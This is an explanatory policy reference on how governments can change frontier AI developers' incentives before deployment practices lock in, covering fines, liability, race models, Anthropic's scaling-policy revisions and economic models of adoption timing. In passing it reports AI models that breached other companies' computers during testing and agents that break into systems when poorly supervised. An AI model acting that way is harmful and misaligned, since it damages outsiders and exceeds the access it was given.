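# How Governments Can Shape AI Developers' Incentives Before Deployment Practices Become Entrenched

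## AI developers' incentives and the ways governments can change them

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several US state laws set the threshold for this category at 10^26 computing operations used in training. These companies largely decide for themselves how carefully to test a model before other people use it, and governments have started to consider how to influence those decisions. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills that US state lawmakers introduced in 2025, nearly double the 2024 total. Almost 150 became law, on subjects ranging from deepfakes and biased hiring software to rogue AI systems.

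A government can order a developer to do something, or use a fine, lawsuit, contract or grant to change what the developer stands to gain or lose. Any such measure is a lever. Some levers work ex ante, before harm occurs, as when a regulator must approve a product. Liability works ex post, when a court decides who pays for harm that has already occurred.

People who argue for using these levers on AI often cite two aims. The first is to make systems controllable, so that their operators can observe, correct, restrict and stop them. The second is democratic accountability, which means that elected bodies, courts and the public can learn what a developer does, demand reasons and impose consequences. A company can meet the first aim without the second if it keeps tight control over a model but tells nobody how.

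### What a developer decides before release

Before releasing a model, a developer chooses how much to test it, whom to give access, what to monitor and when to ship. Choices that a company repeats from model to model become its deployment practices. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary risk framework from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes such choices in fair detail. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the company promises several safeguards, or measures that make a system safer or easier to control: filters that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions from those filters for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone would need to copy it). Anthropic's chief executive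 and a designated officer decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the board takes part in some cases.

The company's interest in these choices differs from the public's, most obviously because much of the possible harm falls on other people, which economists call an externality. Such harm can occur before any customer uses the product. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* refers to models that breached other companies during testing. The developer suffers some of the embarrassment and may pay some of the costs, but the intrusion happens on the other companies' computers.

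Competition widens the gap between developers' interests and society's. In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021) describe a situation in which society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but the drawbacks of doing so deter each individual. They write mainly about engineers, who risk their jobs by objecting to a product, but extend the point to firms, since a company that takes on the ethical burden alone may lose ground to its competitors. They concede that careful development is sometimes a selling point.

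Safety would be a selling point more often if buyers could observe it. A customer can try out a model's coding ability in an afternoon but has no comparable way to check how it would respond to a determined attacker. Developers also struggle to assess their models' risks. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but these results don't establish that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end.

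### An accounting rule

A simple sum helps to keep track of what each lever does. It is a deliberate simplification, devised for this reference and not taken from any published model. A developer adopts a safeguard when

C + D < B + pF + qH + V

The table defines the terms, gives each a value for an invented case, and lists the levers that act on it.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example | Levers that move it |
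|---|---|---|---|
| C | Direct cost of the safeguard | $20 million | Public funding of tests and tools |
| D | Profit lost through later release | $100 million | Release rules that bind rivals too |
| B | Private benefit, such as fewer failures and a better name | $30 million | Disclosure duties that let buyers compare |
| pF | Fall in the chance of a fine (p) times its size (F) | 0 | Audits raise p, heavier fines raise F |
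| qH | Fall in the chance of paying damages (q) times the amount (H) | $10 million | Liability law |
| V | Profit on sales, or funding, that depends on the safeguard | 0 | Government purchasing and grants |

In the example, a developer considers four weeks of extra testing. The tests cost $20 million, and each week of delay costs $25 million in profit. No law requires the tests, so skipping them carries no fine. A serious accident would cost outsiders $20 billion, and the tests would cut its probability by one percentage point. The developer expects courts to make it pay $1 billion of that, so qH = 0.01 × $1 billion, or $10 million. Total costs are $120 million and total gains are $40 million, so the company ships without the tests. The tests would have prevented $200 million in expected harm, but the developer counted only $10 million of it.

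Suppose the government also fines developers $250 million for skipping the tests, and inspectors catch one omission in five. The expected penalty (the fine times the chance that the regulator imposes it) is $50 million. This raises the gains from testing to $90 million, which is still too little. If audits catch three omissions in five, the expected penalty rises to $150 million and the developer tests. Curl and Rozenshtein treat the choice between certain and severe penalties as a separate design question.

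Governments can also combine levers. With the weaker inspections, a government contract that brings $40 million in profit and is open only to tested models raises the total to $130 million, which is just enough. Tougher liability would help less in this case. If courts made the developer pay $4 billion after an accident instead of $1 billion, qH would rise by $30 million.

Suppose that $70 million of D consists of sales that rivals would capture during the four weeks. A rule that makes every developer wait removes that loss and lowers the total cost from $120 million to $50 million, close to the $40 million that the developer gains anyway. The lost sales were never much of a loss to the public, because the customers would have bought a similar product from someone else. An approval requirement goes further by making the whole release depend on the safeguard, so that V becomes as large as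 the profit from the model.

Assigning real numbers to these symbols is the hard part. Nobody knows whether a given test cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point or by a hundredth of a point. Companies also act from conviction, which the rule can only include as part of B.

### Why rivals make delay expensive

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams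 and ranges from 0 (a rival's success is as good as the team's own) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning, compared with letting a rival win, is worth s × e, so the cut gains the team εse/µ. Against this stands the extra risk of disaster if the team does win, which happens with probability 1/n, for a loss of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when gain and loss are equal:

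s = µ/(en)

The teams choose complete safety if µ is at least en. When µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2 if there are two teams and s = 1/5 if there are five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving enmity to e = 1/2 eliminates the risk with two teams and lowers it to 60% with five.

In this model, more enmity raises D directly, because a team loses more when someone else arrives first. More rivals don't change the gain from a small cut in precautions, but they raise D relative to B by making a team's own precautions less likely to matter, since some other team will probably win. In an actual market, extra rivals presumably have both effects, because each one is another company that might ship during the delay.

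But extra teams make the race safer if capability matters a lot and teams know their own capability but not their rivals'. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats a large field. Information about capabilities mostly makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds once each team knows its own capability.

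The model also assumes a finish line and a single winner. According to an analysis in Lawfare, AI development has neither, because knowledge leaks and a leader who speeds up often pulls competitors along. Google published the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. If the analysis is right, a lead is worth less than developers think and D is smaller than they fear, but they still base their decisions on that fear. Research summarised by UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, offers more hope for voluntary restraint. According to this research, when one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too.

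### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic tried to make such a commitment in its first scaling policy, of September 2023, which tied stricter safeguards to set levels of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. But Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a footnote let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and that the second version of the policy widened this exception to cases where a competitor was about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

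Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic argued mainly that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a company executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." In its announcement, Anthropic added that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for more advanced models. It cited a RAND report that calls the highest standard of protection for model weights "currently not possible."

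The accounting rule fits this pattern fairly well. Anthropic introduced its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, alone and at what it called reasonable cost, and it kept them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. Anthropic gave up the promise whose C and D might become enormous. Its remaining commitment to delay a highly capable model depends largely on its rivals. It will delay if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk and it has not yet matched them. No company can bring about the second condition alone, but a government that binds all developers can, and the policy names third-party governance of the whole industry as probably the best route.

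The case should be read with caution because Anthropic benefits from its own explanation and concedes in its policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The company was therefore responding to a race it only expected to lose. Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at the research organisation GovAI, doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and note that the old pledge gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. They still think the company is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they observe that the regular risk reports introduced under the new policy rely largely on what the company says about itself.

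The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* records four further revisions. On 30 November 2026, after the company had listed its shares, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic accepted the delay although it had made no binding pledge and had no promise from its rivals.

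Competition for staff and criticism may both give AI developers reason to adopt safety practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which job candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and those companies then take an interest in it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its market debut, and that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company.

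Investors did not appear to mind the delay. The shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, points out that a large index provider was adding the stock at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. A more awkward problem, it adds, is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Rivals have little reason to match a pause they cannot verify.

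### Acting before practices settle

A government that wants to change developers' incentives must also decide when to act. Practices that are easy to change in a young industry can become hard to change once customers, staff and suppliers have adapted to them. This is called lock-in, and it can keep a practice in place even if people would now prefer another.

Acting early has its own difficulty. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen"; by the time the need is apparent, change has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming." This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. He proposed keeping technologies flexible and decisions small enough to correct, so that people could learn from mistakes without serious loss. Formal models of timing are attempts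 to estimate the value of this flexibility.

Strümke and colleagues expect legislation to lose out to customary practice in AI, because it moves more slowly than the technology and may arrive only after that practice is established. The history of scaling policies partly supports this expectation. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Williams and Freund trace those requirements to the scaling policies that companies had first written for themselves.

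## How ways of deploying AI become hard to reverse

Unlike the scaling policies, most lasting deployment practices are not backed by law. They become harder to change as more customers, workers and suppliers plan around them.

Economists call this path dependence, which means an outcome depends on past events as well as present conditions. In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. George Stephenson built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, with the same gauge as the coal tramway where he had gained his early experience. Engineers have usually favoured a wider gauge, but more than half of the world's railway routes still use his gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches.

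### What holds a practice in place

A technology has increasing returns to adoption when each new user makes it more attractive to the next. Producers improve it as they gain experience, and users benefit from using the same technology as others, as a railway benefits from using the same track gauge as its neighbours. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could spread this way. A firm that wants to let agents act without human approval will find it easier if thousands of others have already done so, because software, training courses and consultants will exist to support this.

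Switching costs are what a user pays to change systems, including the cost of retraining, converting old records and running both systems during the transition. They can outweigh a benefit that everyone acknowledges. Spain's railways have a different gauge from France's, and the difference has cost more as Spain's economy has become more integrated with the rest of the European Union. Puffert reports that the estimated $5 billion cost of conversion has nevertheless ruled it out.

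Sunk capital, or money already spent on equipment, can lead a company to keep a system that a new company would not choose. Suppose a bank runs a system of unsupervised agents for $10 million a year. A more controllable system would cost $6 million a year to run plus $5 million a year to pay for building it, or $11 million in total. If the unsupervised system also cost $5 million a year to build, a new bank would compare $15 million with $11 million and choose the controllable one. The existing bank has already paid for its system, so it compares $10 million with $11 million and keeps the system it has.

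Puffert considers this the most trivial form of path dependence, since it ends when the equipment wears out. Path dependence lasts much longer if the parts have to fit together. A railway that replaces its worn-out carriages must buy ones that fit the existing track, and when the track wears out, the new track must fit the carriages.

Staffing changes can make a deployment hard to reverse. If a firm gives its case handlers' work to AI agents, it may redesign the remaining jobs, stop hiring case handlers and lose the people who could recognise a bad decision. Restoring human supervision then requires people who know the work, and the firm has stopped training them.

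All these obstacles make reversal difficult, but publishing a model's weights makes it impossible to fully withdraw the model. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can restrict it or switch it off. Once outsiders have downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor a government can recall every copy. Governments can still punish people who host or misuse the copies, and most users may move to newer models, but people who want the old model for a harmful purpose can keep it.

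### Arthur's model of adoption

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed how increasing returns can permanently decide a contest between two technologies. He had already set out the basic model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). In this model, users arrive one at a time in random order. Each has worn-out equipment to replace and cannot wait, so they pick whichever technology is worth more at that moment and keep it.

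Users come in two equally large groups, one that leans towards technology A and one that leans towards B. Let n_A and n_B be the numbers who have already chosen each. For a user who leans towards B, technology A is worth a + rn_A and technology B is worth b + rn_B, where b is larger than a, and r is the value that each earlier adopter adds. This user chooses A anyway when

r(n_A − n_B) > b − a

The left side is the advantage that A gets from its lead, and the right side is the user's own preference for B.

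The model applies to practices as well as machines. Suppose practice A allows agents to act without approval, while practice B requires staff to approve every important action. In this invented example, banks prefer B by 10 units of value, start-ups prefer A by 10 units, and each earlier adopter of a practice adds 0.5 units to its value. As long as neither practice leads by more than 20 adopters, banks choose B and start-ups choose A, and the lead rises and falls at random. Once A leads by 21, its lead is worth 10.5 units to a bank, so banks choose A as well and every later choice widens the gap.

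A government that prefers B could pay new adopters to choose it. The table gives the payment per adopter above which each group would choose B.

| Lead of A, in adopters | Value of that lead | Payment needed by a bank | Payment needed by a start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | none | 15 |
| 30 | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| 100 | 50 | 40 | 60 |

When A leads by 30, a subsidy of a little over 5 units per adopter brings the banks back to B but not the start-ups. A's lead then stops growing but doesn't reliably shrink, so the government has to keep paying. A subsidy of a little over 25 units brings everyone to B, and if the payments continue, A eventually disappears from new purchases. Arthur warned that subsidies are a poor way to preserve a balance between two technologies, because they are either too small to revive the losing technology or large enough to drive out the winning one.

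The same money has more effect at the start. Suppose that, before anyone has chosen, the government starts paying 5 units to every adopter of B. Banks now prefer B by 15 units and abandon it only if A leads by more than 30. Start-ups prefer A by only 5 units and abandon it as soon as B leads by more than 10. By the standard mathematics of coin-toss games, B's chance of taking the whole market rises from 50% to 74%. If A already led by 100, the same payment would not change any adopter's decision.

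Without the subsidy, the contest lasts 441 adoptions on average, which could be a small fraction of the eventual market. Someone who knows everyone's preferences can calculate the odds but can't predict the winner, because that depends on who happens to arrive first.

In this example, each practice suits somebody. Arthur also constructed a case, which Puffert reproduces, in which adopters get a lower total payoff than they could have. Technology A is worth 10 units to its first user and gains 1 unit with every ten adoptions. Technology B is worth only 4 units at first but gains 3 with every ten. The first user picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and later users keep choosing it for the same reason. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19 units, whereas B would have been worth 31 if the same people had chosen it. A user who then switched to B alone would get 4.

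Lock-in in this model depends on returns continuing to rise. Suppose that additional adopters stop adding to a practice's value after the first 15, because enough software and training exist by then. A's lead is then worth at most 7.5 units to a bank that prefers B, which is less than the value the bank places on that preference, so the two practices coexist indefinitely. Some technologies get worse as they spread. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Competition for chips and electricity might have a similar effect on AI.

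### Reactors and keyboards

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) used the theory to explain why light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, dominate the market although many consider them inferior to other designs. The US Navy chose light water for its submarines and paid for much of its development. When the government wanted a civilian plant, Admiral Hyman Rickover's team adapted a naval design. The government valued speed because it wanted to show the world a peaceful use of nuclear technology during the Cold War. The plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, was operating less than four years after construction began, according to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*. Private companies then chose the design engineers had the most experience with, and every new plant added to that experience.

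Light-water reactors became the dominant design, though their success was not obvious at first. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, cites Cowan's finding that heavy-water reactors, which use a rarer form of water, initially had lower running costs and were probably safer. Canada built heavy-water reactors and still has them, so a country could avoid the dominant design if it was willing to develop an alternative itself.

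It is harder to establish whether the world got the wrong reactor, because nobody gave the alternatives the same money and decades of practice, and they might have developed expensive problems of their own. The case is better evidence of how the reactor's spread began. The navy was choosing an engine for submarines, and its decision influenced civilian power stations around the world. A government that buys AI for its own purposes could have a similar influence without intending it.

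The economic historian Paul David describes a similar history for typewriters in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys to stop the machine's metal bars from jamming, and the arms maker Remington finished the layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Competitors soon sold typewriters without the jamming bars, and some had a home row of ten letters that could spell more than 70% of English words. But when touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, teachers taught it on Remington's layout.

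Employers then bought QWERTY machines because they could find typists for them, and learners chose QWERTY because employers had the machines. Since typists could not easily change their habits, and changing a keyboard was cheap, the main rival manufacturers began offering QWERTY as an option between 1895 and 1905. They stayed in business, but their own keyboard layouts disappeared.

David thought the industry had settled on the wrong system. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who retrained on the Dvorak keyboard, a design from 1932, repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. According to Puffert, they showed that the claims of a dramatic advantage for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, and the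 experiments they preferred support the conclusion that retraining a typist could never recover its cost. They also cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2% to 6%. Puffert cites a higher estimate of about 10%, from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman.

The two sides partly argued about different things. Liebowitz and Margolis make a good case that nobody should pay to replace QWERTY today, but they did not answer David's account of how typing schools helped it to win. David was still replying to the sceptics in a 1999 paper, *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* Liebowitz and Margolis's objection matters more for a government, because a practice that is hard to change may not be worth changing.

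### When the market can correct a bad choice

In *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1995) extended the objection to the whole theory. They accept that early events often have lasting effects. Some of these effects are harmless. Others look regrettable in hindsight, but nobody could have known better at the time, and fixing them now would not be worthwhile. They doubt that people often stay with a choice they know to be bad and could profitably correct, and argue that models with this result need implausible assumptions.

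Arthur's second example illustrates their reasoning. Suppose a company owns technology B and understands where the market is heading. It can sell below cost to the first 20 customers, compensating them for the difference in value between B and an A that nobody has adopted. This compensation totals about 63 units. After 90 adoptions, B is worth 31 units to the next user, compared with 10 for a still-unused A, so the company can raise its price and recover the money many times over. Arthur excluded this possibility by assuming that nobody owns either technology or manipulates its price.

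AI models have owners who can cut prices and offer to move a customer's data, which is a fairly strong reason to doubt that businesses will stay with a worse model merely because it came first. This reasoning applies less to safeguards. Nobody owns the practice of having staff approve an agent's actions, so no company can pay early adopters to take it up and recover the money by charging later ones. Much of the benefit also goes to people who buy nothing, such as those whose computers a badly supervised agent would have broken into.

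The market failed to replace the small, old wagons that carried coal on British railways. Most of them belonged to collieries and other users, not to the railways. Research by the historian Peter Scott, which Puffert summarises, found that larger wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% a year. But a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and no single company could make that happen. The law also required railways to carry the old wagons at fixed rates or compensate their owners. The wagons stayed in use until the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries after the Second World War.

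The estimates are open to dispute, as another historian had defended small wagons as convenient for coal users. Nobody has counted the cost of changing the property rules, so Liebowitz and Margolis could still argue that the remedy was too expensive. But the case shows how regulation can help cause lock-in. The rules protected wagon owners from exploitation by the railways in the nineteenth century, but later made modernisation more expensive. A government that writes a particular AI practice into law likewise risks making that practice harder to replace.

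Pest control in farming is a closer parallel to a safety practice. Some farmers control pests partly with predatory insects, but chemicals that drift over from neighbouring fields kill those insects. Puffert cites work by Cowan and Philip Gunby which found that the method is practical only if all nearby farms use it, and that persuading them all often costs too much. A farmer who prefers the insects may therefore still spray. Farmers sometimes switched when new pests invaded or existing pests became resistant to the chemicals. Frontier developers face a similar problem with unilateral pauses, although the pressure on them comes from competition for customers.

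### Models, suppliers, infrastructure and practices

How hard it is to reverse a way of deploying AI depends on what users and developers would have to replace. Individual models seem the easiest to replace. Developers release new ones so quickly that Anthropic's long laboratory trial of biological risk was out of date by the time it ended. A rule that governs one named model may therefore still be in force after that model has been replaced. Models with published weights are the exception, because copies remain after the developer has moved on.

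Customers could become locked in to one AI supplier, but the evidence for this is weaker than the size of the leading companies suggests. Google published the transformer and OpenAI overtook it, and Dario Amodei has said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is evidence that competitors can catch up technically, but not that customers can switch cheaply. A better test would measure how many business customers change supplier each year and what the change costs them. If suppliers copy one another's interfaces, as typewriter makers copied the QWERTY layout, switching will get cheaper, but the shared way of working could become more entrenched because customers would find it at every supplier.

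Developers have spent heavily on data centres that last for years, but these can run a well-tested model as easily as a poorly tested one. Money already spent also doesn't change the accounting rule for safeguards, because the developer bears that expense whether or not it delays a release. Debt can change the rule indirectly, because a company that needs next month's revenue to meet its repayments risks insolvency if it waits, and that risk adds to D, the cost of delay. Capital would matter more if a safeguard required different chips or buildings, because developers might then have to wait for the old ones to wear out before adopting it.

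A technical design can also become hard to leave even when users can switch freely. Gans models an economy with two AI designs, A and B, whose qualities are Q_A and Q_B. Its sectors lie on a line from 0 to 1. The sector at point i produces (1 − i)Q_A with design A and iQ_B with design B, so sectors near 0 are better suited to A. The share of sectors that use A is

Q_A/(Q_A + Q_B)

Suppose each sector of the economy chooses between two designs, A and B, and sectors are spread evenly from 0 to 1 by how well B suits them. A sector at position x produces Q_A(1 − x) with A and Q_B·x with B, where Q_A and Q_B are the quality of each design. If the designs are equally good, each gets half of the economy. If research has made A twice as good (Q_A = 2, Q_B = 1), A gets two thirds. This includes the sector at 0.6, which is naturally better suited to B but produces 0.8 with A and only 0.6 with B. If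 A turned out to be harmful and everyone had to move to B, the sector at 0.1 would see its output fall from 1.8 to 0.1. Switching itself is free in this model, but moving to B lowers output because research has neglected it. The same could happen with more controllable forms of AI if developers put little work into them.

Gans's model is theoretical and includes no estimate of how far apart real AI designs are. He also cites cases in which governments forced a change after the harm was known, such as the move from leaded to unleaded petrol, so even an established technology can be replaced.

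Developers would now find it difficult to stop publishing risk frameworks, because California, New York and the European Union require publication. The frameworks' contents have been much easier to change, as when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic's later decision to delay a training run is good evidence that developers can still slow down. It is weaker evidence that they could permanently adopt a costly safeguard, since they would have to keep the safeguard through every later release, whereas a delay is temporary.

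The example of the typists suggests that the firmer kind of lock-in could develop among customers, whom no developer controls. Surveys of how many firms use AI are a poor guide to this lock-in because they count a company whose staff occasionally consult a chatbot the same as one that has closed a department and given its work to agents. The first company could stop using AI immediately, while the second would need to find people who still know how to do the work. Developers face the same problem themselves if AI writes so much of their code that few engineers can check it.

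Reversing a practice may also become more expensive if firms that profit from it lobby to keep it. With this kind of lock-in, a government could still replace models and change suppliers, but restoring human supervision would become steadily harder. Keeping supervision possible, for example through records that people can read and a tested way to continue working when the agents are off, would cost much less before firms redesign their jobs than afterwards.

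## When to intervene: models of acting early and waiting

Economists have modelled the Collingridge dilemma to find out when a government should act before it knows how harmful a technology is. In these models, acting early usually means making firms hold back, while waiting means letting them go ahead. The conclusions differ mainly because the models have different assumptions about whether society learns that a technology is harmful as time passes, by using the technology, or in both ways.

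### Learning as time passes

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy in which every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, which they call a disaster. Sectors that use it then suffer damage every year, and some can't switch back. In one of their examples, secondary schools might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

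Let µ be the probability that the technology is of the kind that leads to a disaster. If it is, the disaster arrives at a rate of λ per year, so λ = 0.1 means an average wait of ten years. Each year without a disaster is mildly good news, and the belief changes according to

dµ/dt = −λµ(1 − µ)

With λ = 0.1, it takes about 22 years without a disaster for µ to fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The number of users doesn't appear in the equation, so society learns at the same rate even if nobody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption mostly for simplicity, but they also argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology has spread everywhere.

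A planner who cares about the whole of society compares the gain from adopting now with the risk of getting stuck. The planner lets a sector adopt if the yearly damage it would suffer after a disaster is below a threshold L, where

(L − α)/(ρ − g_N) = (α − e^(−q))/(µλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − g_O)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| L | Highest yearly damage at which a sector should adopt, as a multiple of the new technology's quality | To be found |
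| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| e^q | Quality of the new technology divided by that of the old | 1.5 |
| ρ | Discount rate, the yearly rate at which future output loses value | 0.05 |
| g_N | Growth rate of the new technology's quality | 0.03 |
| g_O | Growth rate of the old technology's quality | 0.02 |
| µ | Probability that a disaster will happen | 0.5, then 0.1 |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is to be one | 0.1 |
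| η | Chance that a sector using the new technology can't switch back | 0.5 |

The first term on the right is this year's gain from adopting, divided by the yearly chance of getting stuck. The second is the present value of the old technology's output, which a sector loses if it gets stuck.

When µ is 0.5, the gain is 1 − 1/1.5, or 0.333, and the yearly chance of getting stuck is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.025, so the first term is 13.3. The second is 0.667/0.03, or 22.2. The difference is −8.9, and multiplying it by ρ − g_N (0.02) and adding α gives a threshold of about 0.82. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage is at least as large as the new technology's output, which here means at least 1. That is above the threshold, so no sector should adopt the technology.

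When µ is 0.1, the first term rises to 66.7 and the threshold to about 1.89. If damage across sectors is spread evenly from 1 to 5, the safest 22% of sectors should now adopt.

Suppose µ is still 0.5 but the chance of getting stuck after a disaster (η) is 0.25 instead of 0.5. The threshold is then about 1.09, so the safest 2% or so of sectors can adopt immediately. Since µ and η enter the formula only as a product, halving η has the same effect as halving µ, which would take 11 years without a disaster. Measures that keep a deployment reversible, such as a tested way to continue working when AI agents are off, lower η and so let society start using a technology sooner at the same level of risk.

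### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

With µ at 0.1, raising the new technology's growth rate from 0.03 to 0.04 lowers the threshold from 1.89 to 1.44 and halves the share of sectors that should adopt it, from 22% to 11%.

The reason is that damage grows with the technology's capabilities. A stuck sector's damage grows at 3% a year and the planner discounts it at 5%, so the present value of all future damage is 50 times the first year's damage. At 4% growth, it is 100 times. The gain from adopting this year instead of next year is the same in both cases. When a technology grows quickly, a short delay forfeits little compared with the benefits of later decades, but getting stuck with a harmful version does a great deal of damage.

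This calculation holds the current quality of both technologies fixed. Over time, faster growth also widens the new technology's lead, which favours adoption. This second effect can outweigh the precautionary effect at first, but Acemoglu and Lensman prove that the precautionary effect is larger after some date.

In their simulation, the probability of disaster starts at 20%, and both technologies start with the same quality. Adoption begins slowly and speeds up as confidence grows. The new technology reaches every sector in about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and in almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

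Those figures are a poor guide to a real timetable. Acemoglu and Lensman obtained the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for less severe misuses. They also assumed that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. They acknowledge huge uncertainty about these values.

The result's direction depends on how damage changes as the technology improves. The journal version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), limits the claim to damage that is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. Disinformation probably fits this description, because a better writing system produces more persuasive lies. Harm from a system's mistakes might fit badly, since a more capable system may make fewer of them.

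Rapid progress can also give a firm its own reason to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how businesses adopt AI, shows that as the technology improves, AI becomes more valuable but an irreversible commitment becomes less attractive, because something better will soon be available. A small trial is better than either waiting or full deployment if the firm learns enough from it and its cost is limited. A firm whose system can easily incorporate later AI models has less reason to wait.

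### What firms would do without a rule

Firms in the Acemoglu and Lensman model apply the same threshold as the planner but count only the damage they would suffer themselves. In one illustration, a firm's own damage is the square root of society's. When the threshold is 1.89, such a firm adopts if the damage to society is below 3.57. On the scale of 1 to 5, 64% of sectors adopt, although only 22% should.

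A tax on use could close the gap. For a sector in the example where society's damage is 3 and the firm's is 1.73, the right tax is 32% of what the sector produces with the new technology. A firm that holds back is certain to avoid the tax, so in the accounting rule the tax works like a fine with p = 1. As time passes without a disaster, growing confidence should lower the tax, while the growing damage that a disaster would do should raise it.

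Setting a separate tax for each sector would be difficult because the government would have to know the damage in every one. A single tax for all sectors works perfectly only if the sectors that would hurt society most would also hurt their own firms most. Acemoglu and Lensman give social media as a counterexample, because disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platform.

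They suggest banning the technology until a set date in the sectors where it could do the most harm, and allowing it in the others. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term usually refers to a supervised trial. If firms in every sector ignore part of the damage, some policy of this kind always does better than no regulation. This is the clearest theoretical argument for early rules, because the government only needs to know which sectors would suffer most in a disaster, not whether one is coming.

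### Learning only through use

The argument changes if a ban also stops society from learning. Acemoglu and Lensman assume what Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls "lab learning". He thinks it works well for drugs and physical products, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once millions use it.

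Gans models two periods. AI brings a benefit b for each unit of adoption, and if it is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The government chooses the level of adoption x in the first period, from 0 (a ban) to 1 (full adoption). If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in that period is also x. If no harm appears, the probability of harm falls from µ to

µ(1 − x) / (µ(1 − x) + 1 − µ)

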